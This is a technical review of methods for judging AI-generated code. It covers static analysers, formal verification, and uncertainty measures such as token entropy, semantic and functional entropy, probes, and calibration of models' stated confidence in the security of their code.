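Rahman and colleagues avoided both problems by running security tests and counting findings from the right family of CWEs as matches. They used four analysers: Bandit, Semgrep, and the C and C++ tools Cppcheck and Flawfinder. The analysers gave a matching finding on 15% of working but insecure programs and on 12% of secure ones. At these rates, discarding every working program in the study with a matching finding would remove about one program in eight and lower the insecure share only from 37.4% to 36.6%.

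The tools did no better at comparing programs written for the same task. When a model had produced both secure and insecure working programs, choosing the one with the fewest findings gave a secure program 55.7% of the time, compared with 54% for choosing at random. The four tools did not include CodeQL, so data tracking might improve on this, but the SecurityEval results suggest it would still miss most of the flaws.

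### Why the figures differ

De Moura and colleagues quote the 79% recall of Meta's detector next to the SecurityEval results, and the two seem hard to reconcile. Most of the difference probably comes from how the benchmarks' designers chose the tasks.

Lunghi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They scanned working programs from the same three open-weight models on several Python benchmarks, so the main difference between benchmarks was the choice of tasks. On SecEvalPlus, where many of the weaknesses have no pattern for a rule to match, Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, whose designers had kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it, the two tools flagged 80% to 94%.

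Bhatt and colleagues selected their tasks in much the same way. They ran the detector on open-source code and turned each flagged line into a prompt, using either the ten lines before it or an instruction that a language model wrote from the surrounding code. If a model repeats the original mistake, the detector's rules will probably match it. The 79% is therefore a reasonable estimate for flaws like those the rules cover, but it reflects few of the flaws that have no rule.

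| Tool and programs | Insecure programs flagged | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and Bandit on RiskyPy (Lunghi and colleagues) | 80–94% | Tasks whose solutions one of the tools had flagged |
| Meta's detector (Bhatt and colleagues) | 79% | Open-source code that the detector had flagged |
| Semgrep on BaxBench (Lunghi and colleagues) | 32–42%, leaving out a model with only 12 working programs | Web applications that researchers attack with exploits |
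| CodeQL on Copilot's code (Siddiq and Santos) | At most 25% | CWE entries, analysers' documentation, earlier research and new examples |
| Four analysers (Rahman and colleagues) | 15% | Tasks with functional and security tests |
| Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus (Lunghi and colleagues) | 4–6% | Tasks with functional and security tests |

High recall is of little use if the analysers also flag most secure programs. On RiskyPy, they flagged 94% of the insecure programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and, calculating from the reported rates, about 86% of the secure ones. RiskyPy's labels are rough because a language model assigned them, and the two experts who checked a sample of 50 programs agreed with each other on only 33. BaxBench avoids this problem by taking its labels from real attacks, but the flags were no more useful there. Attacks succeeded against 41% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working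 applications and 38.6% of the ones the analysers flagged.

One Semgrep rule accounts for much of the BaxBench result. It warns about servers that accept connections from any network address, which is sensible advice for a developer testing a website on a laptop. The BaxBench tasks require this setting because the tests couldn't reach the application otherwise. Meta's detector, with 96% precision, avoids this sort of error partly because the labels follow a looser standard. They can count a risky call as an insecure practice even if no attacker could exploit it.

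The lower rows of the table are the better guide for code that nobody selected with a scanner. An analyser is still worth running because it takes little effort and can catch problems such as `eval` on user input, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the code is secure.

### Proving that errors are absent

Formal verification can provide stronger evidence by proving mathematically that no input can cause certain errors. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) applied it to C programs from nine models, using a tool called ESBMC.

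The tool treats a program as a sequence of states. A state $s$ consists of the current position in the program and the values of all its variables. Let $I(s_0)$ mean that $s_0$ is a possible starting state, $T(s_i, s_{i+1})$ that the program can move from one state to the next, and $\varphi(s_i)$ that nothing has gone wrong in state $s_i$. An error within $k$ steps is possible exactly when some sequence of states satisfies

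$$I(s_0) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg\varphi(s_i)$$

A program called a solver then searches for such a sequence. If it finds one, that sequence is a counterexample, a specific run that ends in the error. For a program that adds two numbers, the solver could return 2,147,483,647 and 1, whose sum is too large for a standard C integer and wraps round to −2,147,483,648. If no such sequence exists, the program is free of that error for $k$ steps.

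The limit on $k$ greatly affects the results. An earlier version of the study examined loops only to a depth of one, so a program whose error appeared only on the second pass counted as free of vulnerabilities. In the newer study, Tihanyi and colleagues let the tool keep increasing the depth until it found an error, completed a proof or reached 500 seconds.

Removing near-duplicates from a collection of 331,000 programs left 310,531. ESBMC found vulnerabilities in 62.07% of these and proved 8.27% free of the errors it checks for. It ran out of time on 26.99%, and the rest caused processing errors. The 62.07% is a lower bound, since some of the programs ESBMC didn't finish checking probably have such errors too.

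Some of these errors are not security problems. In the paper's opening example, ESBMC reports buffer overflows where a program uses `scanf` to read two integers. Reading text of unlimited length with `scanf` is dangerous, but an integer goes into a variable of fixed size, so there is no buffer for an attacker to overflow. Overflows on `scanf` make up 28% of reported errors, so the 62% probably includes some programs that nobody could exploit.

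ESBMC's proofs are also narrow, covering 33 kinds of error, mostly in the handling of memory and arithmetic. They don't cover SQL injection or malicious scripts in web pages, because a proof would need a mathematical model of how the database or browser interprets text. They don't cover weak cryptography either, so code that hashes passwords without a salt could pass.

Verification takes far more computing time than scanning. On a trial set of 1,000 programs, increasing the time limit from 1 second to 300 raised the number found vulnerable from 336 to 491 and reduced the number undecided from 177 to 25, but total running time rose from 13 minutes to 28 hours. For the full collection, Tihanyi and colleagues used a machine with 192 processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory, and estimated that the job could take up to ten days. That is under a minute of machine time per program, but the programs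 averaged only 86 lines, and more than a quarter remained undecided.

### Building the guarantee into generation

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that checking finished code will never be enough. The most valuable flaws often sit in code that seldom runs, such as error handling, and a checker that finds nothing may have missed flaws that an attacker with a better model or more time might reach. Code that withstands current tools may also fail as those tools improve over the next year.

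Livshits doubts that formal verification will fit the way people now use models. Proving that a program does what it is supposed to do requires a precise statement of its purpose, and somebody has to confirm that the statement is right. With Astrogator, the user writes the request in a readable formal language, and the system checks the model's code against it. Across 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A person has to check the remaining cases, which a developer who accepts every suggestion from a model is unlikely to do.

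Livshits would rather restrict what a model can write in the first place. For example, the system could insert a bounds check at every array access, as some programming languages do automatically, or clean all text before it goes into a web page. This is hard with a model that writes one token at a time. A half-written function that hasn't yet cleaned its input may do so three lines later, so the system can't tell whether to intervene. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate the whole program together, so the system can check all of it.

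The paper has no experiment showing that this works, though the argument is convincing for buffer overflows and malicious scripts, where the same protection suits almost any program. The argument is much weaker for `delete_account`. A system could enforce an ownership check only if someone had specified who owns each account and who may delete it, and a static analyser also lacks that information.

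## Measuring how uncertain a model is about its code

A static analyser works only from the finished program. The model that wrote the program can supply more evidence, such as the probability it gave each token and its other answers to the same prompt. Researchers use this evidence to estimate how uncertain the model was, on the assumption that uncertain code is wrong more often. "Wrong" here means failing functional tests, which is what the designers of these measures set out to predict. The next section covers whether the measures also find security flaws.

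Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, use a small task that makes a good running example. A function receives a list of 15-character strings, each describing a passenger, and must count the passengers older than 60. The age is in the 12th and 13th characters, which Python writes as `[11:13]` because it counts from zero:

```python
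def count_seniors(details):
    return sum(int(d[11:13]) > 60 for d in details)
```

A version with `>=` instead of `>` wrongly counts people who are exactly 60, and one with `[0:3]` reads part of the phone number instead of the age.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest measures use probabilities that the model computes anyway. Generation uncertainty, which Rahman and colleagues use as a baseline, is the average negative log-probability of the tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in a program $P$ written for a prompt $x$:

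$$U(P) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(c_t \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.34. Without the division by $n$, long programs would tend to look more uncertain than short ones.

Averaging over tokens can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a 200-token program and gives every token a probability of 98%, except `>=`, which gets 40%. The generation uncertainty is 0.025. It would have been 0.020 if `>=` had also received 98%, and ordinary variation between programs could easily hide a difference that small.

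*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore averages uncertainty over only the five most uncertain positions. It measures uncertainty at each position by the entropy of the model's prediction, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For the open model Qwen3-14B, this score had an average AUROC of 0.728 on four Python benchmarks, the same as the best earlier method that compares several samples, with less than a third of the compute. Entropy in the comments had an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

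*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison of uncertainty measures here, testing five commercial models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Among the scores computed from the token probabilities of one program, the score based on the most uncertain token was the best in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Its AUROC on the Python problems was between 0.77 and 0.80, while the AUROC of a score equivalent to generation uncertainty fell as low as 0.58.

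*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested 17 scores, most of them based on token probabilities, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none reached an AUROC of 0.70. Which score worked best also varied by model and benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks make heavy use of software libraries, CodeLlama's tokens had an average probability of 0.956 in wrong programs and 0.943 in correct ones. The gap was wider for the least probable tenth of the tokens, which averaged 0.730 in wrong programs and 0.602 in correct ones. The 10% of programs with the highest average probability were all wrong.

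These results make sense because a common mistake can be very predictable. Further training to follow instructions can also raise the probabilities without making them more informative. In OpenCoder, it raised the average token probability in wrong programs from 0.87 to 0.92, while the AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

Calibration doesn't fix scores that fail to separate correct programs from wrong ones. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw scores into estimated probabilities of being correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang judged these estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). For CodeLlama on the MBPP+ benchmark, scaling improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama solved 46% of the tasks, and giving every program a 46% chance of being correct would produce the same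 score, $0.46 \times 0.54 = 0.248$. The scaled estimates were right on average but gave almost no indication of which programs were wrong.

Some uncertainty scores are computed from token probabilities. The probabilities are easy to get from open models, but *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that some closed models do not provide them.

### Asking for a confidence figure

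A user who can't see the probabilities can ask the model how likely its code is to be correct. Bouchard and colleagues had models choose from six answers, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converted the answers to numbers. This requires only one more short reply, but the results were inconsistent. On the Python problems, the AUROC was 0.80 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.60 for the smaller Flash-Lite. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence unreliable for small models. Siddiq and colleagues warn that such figures may reflect habits of language instead of uncertainty. This is plausible because models learn from text in which people write "almost certain" for many reasons.

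A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its code is correct and records the probability of the token "True". It mostly did better than the six-step scale, and on GPT-4o's SQL code it beat every other method in the comparison, with an AUROC of 0.82. However, it works only with models whose token probabilities are available.

### Agreement among samples

Another way to measure uncertainty is to give the model the same prompt several times and compare the programs it writes. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind, HonestCoder. It is based on the observation that a model's programs resemble each other more on tasks the model can solve. HonestCoder samples 20 programs and scores every pair for similarity in wording, syntax, the flow of data between variables, and embedding (a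 list of numbers that summarises the code). Its confidence score is the average over all pairs. On 2,265 Python and Java tasks, HonestCoder's AUROC was 28% higher than the best earlier method's.

Similarity is an imperfect guide to behaviour. The versions of `count_seniors` with `>` and `>=` differ by only one character but return different answers. A version that uses a loop looks quite different from the one-line version but always returns the same answer. Later methods therefore compare what the programs do.

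### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which other researchers devised for answers in ordinary language, first sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning. For code, that means programs that return the same output for every input. If $p(s \mid x)$ is the total probability of the programs in group $s$, then

$$H(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x)$$

In the simplest version, $p(s \mid x)$ is just the group's share of the samples. Suppose that a model writes `count_seniors` ten times. Seven programs are correct, two use `>=` and one reads the phone number. Then

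$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten programs that all behaved differently would have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, and ten that all behaved alike would have zero, even if all ten used `>=`. The formula measures only how the programs are distributed over the groups, so a model that is reliably right gets the same entropy as one that makes the same mistake every time.

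Weighting programs by the model's own probabilities, instead of counting them equally, can badly understate uncertainty. Sharma and David describe three programs from codegen-6B-mono that each read a different wrong set of characters. The model's probabilities give one program a weight of 0.9995, so the formula above returns less than 0.005, almost the same as for complete agreement. Equal weights give $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. (The formula printed in their paper omits the factor $p(s \mid x)$ before the logarithm, so the entropy of 7.4 they calculate for this example is on a different scale.) Counting also works with models whose probabilities aren't available, and in later experiments, using it instead of weighting made almost no difference to the results.

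### Why grouping is hard

For ordinary language, researchers usually form the groups with a language-inference model, a small network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers that follow from each other are treated as having the same meaning. This method fails for code. Bouchard and colleagues found that such a model put nearly all programs into one group even when they did different things, so the entropy was close to zero for both correct and incorrect programs.

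Functional entropy replaces the language-inference model with a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is asked whether two programs would produce the same output for all valid inputs. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Measure | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Most uncertain token (entropy) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
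| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Groups from language inference | 0.50–0.53, one model 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |

Functional entropy is clearly the best choice for Python, but for Java it is barely better than using the most uncertain token of a single program. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's required boilerplate makes the samples more alike, which leaves less disagreement to measure.

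The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation. Five additional samples capture most of the benefit, and grouping them takes at most 15 questions to the judge. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs to check the groups, over 93% of the programs in a group belonged together. The judge more often made the opposite mistake, wrongly separating 10% to 18% of the Python programs and possibly over 40% of the SQL queries. These errors make the model look less certain than it is, but they did not lower the AUROC.

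A judge that only reads the code can be wrong, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Sharma and David tried to approximate an equivalence check with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and works out the conditions under which it takes each path. A solver then looks for an input on which two programs differ. If one program tests whether a passenger's age is `> 60` and the other tests whether it is `>= 60`, the solver would find a passenger aged exactly 60.

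Sharma and David drew five programs per problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and compared the entropy with the share of tests that the top-ranked program passed. For GPT-3.5 on the easy problems, the correlation was −0.56, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. It was −0.04 with the original language-inference method, and 0.17 when they used the model's own probability for the program instead. For the weaker codegen-6B-mono, the correlation was −0.24. Sharma and David call the correlation strong, which is fair for GPT-3.5 but generous for codegen-6B-mono.

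The solver had ten seconds to find a difference between each pair of programs. If it found none, the two went into the same group, so programs too complicated to analyse in that time counted as agreeing. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave the same tool 30 seconds, and it still often ran out of time. The tool also explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length, unless somebody ruled them out by hand.

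Wei and colleagues compared five ways of grouping programs. Running every program on the same test inputs and grouping those with identical outputs worked best by a clear margin. A language model wrote the inputs in advance. The method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, because it only compares the programs with each other. For seven open models on LiveCodeBench, the correlation between the entropy over these groups and correctness was between −0.60 and −0.74. Entropy computed from token probabilities was almost useless for predicting correctness for most of the models, and for Qwen3-14B it tended to increase with correctness, with a correlation of +0.27.

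Programs that behave differently can end up in the same group if the test inputs don't expose the difference. For example, if no list in the tests includes a passenger aged exactly 60, programs that use `>` are grouped with those that use `>=`, and the entropy of the ten programs above drops from 0.80 to 0.33.

*Code Is More Than Text* instead has the model write complete tests, including the expected outputs. The score is the share of ten such tests that a program fails, so it can reveal an error in a single program. Its AUROC was 0.82 for Qwen3-14B on HumanEval. Combining the score with token entropy and the agreement among ten plain-language plans gave an average AUROC of 0.776 over five models, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method. But a model that misreads "older than 60" when writing a program may well make the same mistake in its tests, which would then miss the error.

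### What disagreement proves

If two programs return different outputs for the same input, and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this observation into a bound. Draw two programs $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ from the model and one input $X$ from a generator of typical inputs, and let $f^*$ be the correct function. The incoherence $I$ and the error $E$ are

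$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big)$$

The programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability $I$ that they differ is at most $2E$. The error $E$ is therefore at least half the incoherence $I$.

On a list of passengers for which the three groups of `count_seniors` programs all return different numbers, two programs drawn at random from the ten (possibly the same one twice) disagree with probability $1 - (0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.46$. At least 23% of the programs must therefore be wrong on this list, and the true share is 30%. If all ten programs used `>=`, the incoherence and the lower bound on the error would both be zero.

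Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of simple Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They compared ten programs per task on 1,000 inputs made by fuzzing (changing existing inputs at random). The programs disagreed in 69% of the MBPP tasks in which the model made any error, and in 66% of such HumanEval tasks. These are percentages of tasks, although the paper's abstract describes the result as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong.

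Agreement between programs was much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement was of error. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and still 19% on those where the ten programs agreed. Drawing more programs helps, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, two programs per task revealed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Going from ten programs to fifty raised the cost of the whole benchmark from $9 to $44.

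The bound also ignores how much the programs disagree. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, argue that programs that differ on one input in ten should count as closer than programs that differ on all ten. They take the first program as the reference and compute

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i} p_i\, d_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, and $d_i$ is the share of test inputs on which that group's output differs from the reference's. (Crashes can count as partial differences.) Suppose the first `count_seniors` program is correct, the two with `>=` differ from it on one list in ten, and the one that reads the phone number differs on nine in ten. The score is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.11$, and most of it comes from the single program that is badly wrong.

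On LiveCodeBench, this score had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models. It was still 0.83 for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 83% of the problems on its first attempt. For the same models, Incoherence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69, and HonestCoder 0.65 to 0.74.

These results depend partly on good inputs, which the fuzzer got by starting from the benchmark's own test cases. When it had to generate inputs from the function's description, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79. It was 0.67 on BigCodeBench, where many tasks have several valid outputs. The guarantee behind incoherence also no longer holds there, because two correct programs can give different outputs. He and colleagues had to group those programs by whether their outputs met the task's requirements instead of by exact output.

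The new score takes about 5.7 seconds per task, including three seconds for sampling. HonestCoder takes about 11 seconds, semantic entropy with a language model as judge about 13, and incoherence about 27, mainly because it uses 1,000 inputs instead of ten. With only three programs and three inputs, the new score takes about two seconds and still has an AUROC of 0.78, which makes it the most practical of these methods when the code is safe to run.

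The comparison with semantic entropy is less certain. He et al. report an AUROC of 0.61 for it with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, while Bouchard et al. report 0.86 for functional entropy with the same model and benchmark. Both used a language model to form the groups, but the sampling temperatures differed, and the questions they asked that model probably did too. A poor result for semantic entropy may therefore be due more to how the grouping was implemented than to the entropy itself.

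*Code-MUE* (2026), another method that compares programs by running them, reports rank correlations with correctness as strong as −0.98. He and colleagues found much weaker correlations, from −0.46 to −0.62, for their score on LiveCodeBench.

### Errors that all samples share

Wei and colleagues measured how often a model repeats a mistake. They sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs made the same error in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. More samples from the same model would not help much in such cases, since they would mostly repeat the error.

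A different model may make a different mistake. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each of the two models, a group of at least five with the same error appeared in only 6% of the problems. Their ensemble semantic entropy averages the group probabilities over $L$ models before computing the entropy:

$$\bar p(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(s \mid x), \qquad H_{\text{ens}}(x) = -\sum_s \bar p(s \mid x)\,\log \bar p(s \mid x)$$

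If one model always writes `>=` and another always writes `>`, each has an entropy of zero, but an ensemble of the two has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An ensemble's entropy always equals the average entropy of its models plus a term for how much they disagree.

Adding GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation with correctness for Qwen3-8B from −0.67 to −0.74, and pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B strengthened it from −0.60 to −0.71. Two models from the same family usually gained less, presumably because they make more of the same mistakes, and gpt-oss-120B gained nothing from a smaller partner in its own family. The comparison is inexact because correctness in the ensemble is averaged over programs from both models. Still, the drop from 31% and 49% to 6% is good evidence that a second model exposes errors that one model repeats confidently. It can't expose an error that both models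 make, such as misreading the same ambiguous sentence in a task.

A team that already uses two models can split the same number of samples between them, as Wei and colleagues did. The main extra requirement is running or paying for the second model.

### Probes on hidden states

Researchers use probes to find signs of an error inside the model. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the hidden states that probes use. Each token has a hidden state at every layer of the network, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers usually take the state of the last token, which can contain information from all the preceding text, or average the states over the answer.

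The simplest probe, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) explains, is a logistic regression. It takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training on programs with known test results sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Another method, Linear Artificial Tomography, takes problems for which the model wrote both a passing and a failing program and subtracts one hidden state from the other. The main direction of these differences then serves as the score. Because each subtraction compares two answers to one problem, this method has less opportunity to learn merely which problems are hard.

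A probe can predict fairly well whether a model's code will be correct from the difficulty of the task alone. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) read the hidden state of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a probe predicted whether the first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, but the AUROC was still 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length. Such a probe can be used to flag tasks the model is likely to get wrong, but it can't be used to choose between two programs for the same prompt, because both get the same score.

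Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on programs from four open models and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best setting. Reading the model's internal state at a single token worked as well as more elaborate methods that followed the states through the whole program. Given a program known to be wrong, the best probe ranked a faulty line among its top three 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were included. The probes also performed worse on kinds of task they were not trained on, so 0.90 is not a good estimate of how well they would work on a new software project.

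A trained probe adds almost no computing time, but it needs access to the model's internal activations, which most commercial services don't provide. Somebody also has to collect tested programs and train a new probe for each model.

In principle, a probe trained on test results can catch errors the model is confident about, because its labels do not depend on the model's confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang found differences between the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs that did not appear in token probabilities, though they describe this analysis as exploratory. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested probes trained to predict semantic entropy instead. These need only one pass through the model, which avoids sampling several programs, but their predictions were only weakly related to correctness. Even a perfect probe of this kind would predict zero entropy if the model wrote the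 same wrong program ten times.

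## Using a model's uncertainty to find insecure code

A working but insecure program has passed its functional tests, so an uncertainty score that only detects bugs can't catch it. The two redirect functions from the CWEval example return the same results for ordinary addresses, although only `redirect_b` is secure. If half of a model's samples resembled `redirect_a` and the other half `redirect_b`, semantic entropy computed on ordinary addresses would be zero. Bouchard and colleagues, whose functional entropy was one of the best predictors of bugs, warn that uncertainty is "not a proxy for security".

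A model's uncertainty could be related to security. Its training data contains both secure and insecure ways to do the same job, so its probabilities might spread out more at the point where it writes insecure code.

### The SPLASH experiment

The most direct test of this idea is *SPLASH*, which Rahman and colleagues published in October 2026. They assembled 899 tasks that have both functional and security tests: 819 Python tasks from SecCodePLT, 64 tasks in Python, C and C++ from CWEval, and 16 that they wrote for less common weaknesses. The prompts don't mention a CWE or a particular security requirement.

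The 12 main generators were GPT-4.1-mini and 11 open-weight models with 1.5 to 33 billion parameters. Each wrote six programs per task. Rahman and colleagues labeled each program by testing it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access and limited memory and time. They left out the few programs that the sandbox could not measure. Of the roughly 64,000 that remained, 38,774 worked, and 37% of those were insecure. SecCodePLT supplied 91% of the programs, so the overall results mainly describe short Python functions.

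A model's average uncertainty about the code it generated was a weak predictor of whether the program was insecure, with an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.47 on CWEval and 0.40 on edits by two coding agents, so in those settings the more confident code was, if anything, more often insecure. The task's CWE number alone was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.77.

Average token probability doesn't predict bugs especially well either. Methods that compare the behaviour of several programs do much better, and *Code-MUE* reports an AUROC above 0.85 on two collections of programming tasks. Rahman and colleagues didn't run such methods on their security labels, but they measured how often a model repeats an insecure answer, which largely determines whether comparing samples can work.

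The uncertainty was also in the wrong places. In one task, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had to write a program that evaluates a mathematical expression supplied by a user. Its program checked the expression against a list of forbidden words and then passed it to `eval`. The program worked but failed the security test. Uncertainty was highest on the line with the list, probably because a programmer could choose many different words to forbid. It was lower on the call to `eval`, which is the flaw.

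Across 4,091 insecure programs, the statement the model was most uncertain about was the vulnerable one in 5% of cases, compared with 9% for a statement picked at random. Static analysers identified the vulnerable statements, so the comparison covers few flaws that consist of a missing check.

### The same flaw in every sample

Each model wrote three programs for each task at each temperature, so a program had at most two siblings from the same model, task and temperature. Of the working but insecure programs, 86% had only insecure siblings, whereas only about 14% would have two insecure siblings if each program independently had a 37% chance of being insecure.

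Some of this repetition comes from the tests. When a test enforces a limit that the prompt never states, nearly every sample fails it, and no uncertainty score could be expected to detect that. But the stronger commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar pattern on a smaller set of 80 tasks. They wrote far fewer insecure programs, but when they did write one, the other samples for the same task were usually insecure too.

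If every sample leaves out the salt, methods based on agreement, such as HonestCoder and semantic entropy, give high confidence. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure on short factual questions, where many wrong answers had a semantic entropy near zero.

### A limit on what token probabilities can reveal

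Rahman and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a stretch of generated code can reveal about security. Suppose a model has written part of a program. Let $W$ be the next stretch of code, such as one statement, and let $S$ be 1 if the finished program passes its security tests and 0 if it fails. Given the prompt and the code so far,

$$I(S; W) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in W} H_t\Big]$$

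Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$. The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing $W$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. The inequality means that the information a stretch of code gives about a program's security is at most the model's uncertainty about which tokens to write in that stretch.

If a model writes `hashlib.sha256(pw.encode())` at this point in practically every sample, any secure samples contain that line as often as the insecure ones do. Neither the line's presence nor its probability of close to 1 helps separate secure samples from insecure ones.

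The bound is useful only when the total entropy is below one bit, because whether a program is secure is at most one bit of information. If each of the ten tokens in a line had a probability of 99.9%, with the rest on a single alternative, their total entropy would be about 0.11 bits, so the line could reveal very little about whether the program is secure. At 99% per token, the total would already be 0.81 bits. The total for a whole program usually exceeds one bit, so the bound is mainly useful for individual lines written with near certainty.

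The bound also applies only to programs that continue from the same starting point. A model could still be less certain on the kinds of task where it tends to write insecure code. The overall AUROC of 0.61 comes mostly from comparing programs from different tasks, so this weak result is an experimental finding and doesn't follow from the bound.

The bound also doesn't limit a reviewer who knows that an unsalted hash is insecure, because that knowledge doesn't come from the generator's probabilities. Rahman and colleagues' own method, audit pressure, relies on such knowledge by having a model review the finished code.

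### Asking models whether their code is secure

A model can also output its confidence that its code is secure. Siddiq and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on the 100 Python tasks in their SALLM benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, 36,000 in total. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and no attack succeeded.

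Siddiq and colleagues obtained confidence figures in four ways:

- They combined the token probabilities of the program, which were available for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.
- They asked the model, in a separate request, for the probability that its code was secure.
- They had the model list possible vulnerabilities before giving that probability.
- They ran all 20 samples for a task through the tests and used the share that passed as the confidence for each one.

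They then measured calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ programs into ten bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that are actually secure. In the Brier score, $p_j$ is a program's confidence, and the outcome $y_j$ is 1 for secure and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j - y_j)^2$$

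$B_i$ is the set of programs in bin $i$, $\text{acc}(B_i)$ is the share of them that are secure, and $\text{conf}(B_i)$ is their average confidence. Zero is the best possible value for both measures.

Suppose a model gives each of ten programs a confidence of 0.8 that it is secure, and two are secure. The ECE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the Brier score is 0.52. If the model had given each program a confidence of 0.2, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.16, but nobody could tell from the confidence values which two programs were secure.

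False trust is the share of all programs that received a confidence of at least 0.8 and were not secure. The table gives the results for stated confidence, averaged over the six temperatures. The constant-guess column, calculated from the secure shares, shows the Brier score from giving every program its model's average chance of being secure.

| Model | Secure programs | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess | False trust |
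|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.463 | 0.377 | 0.12 | 33.9% |
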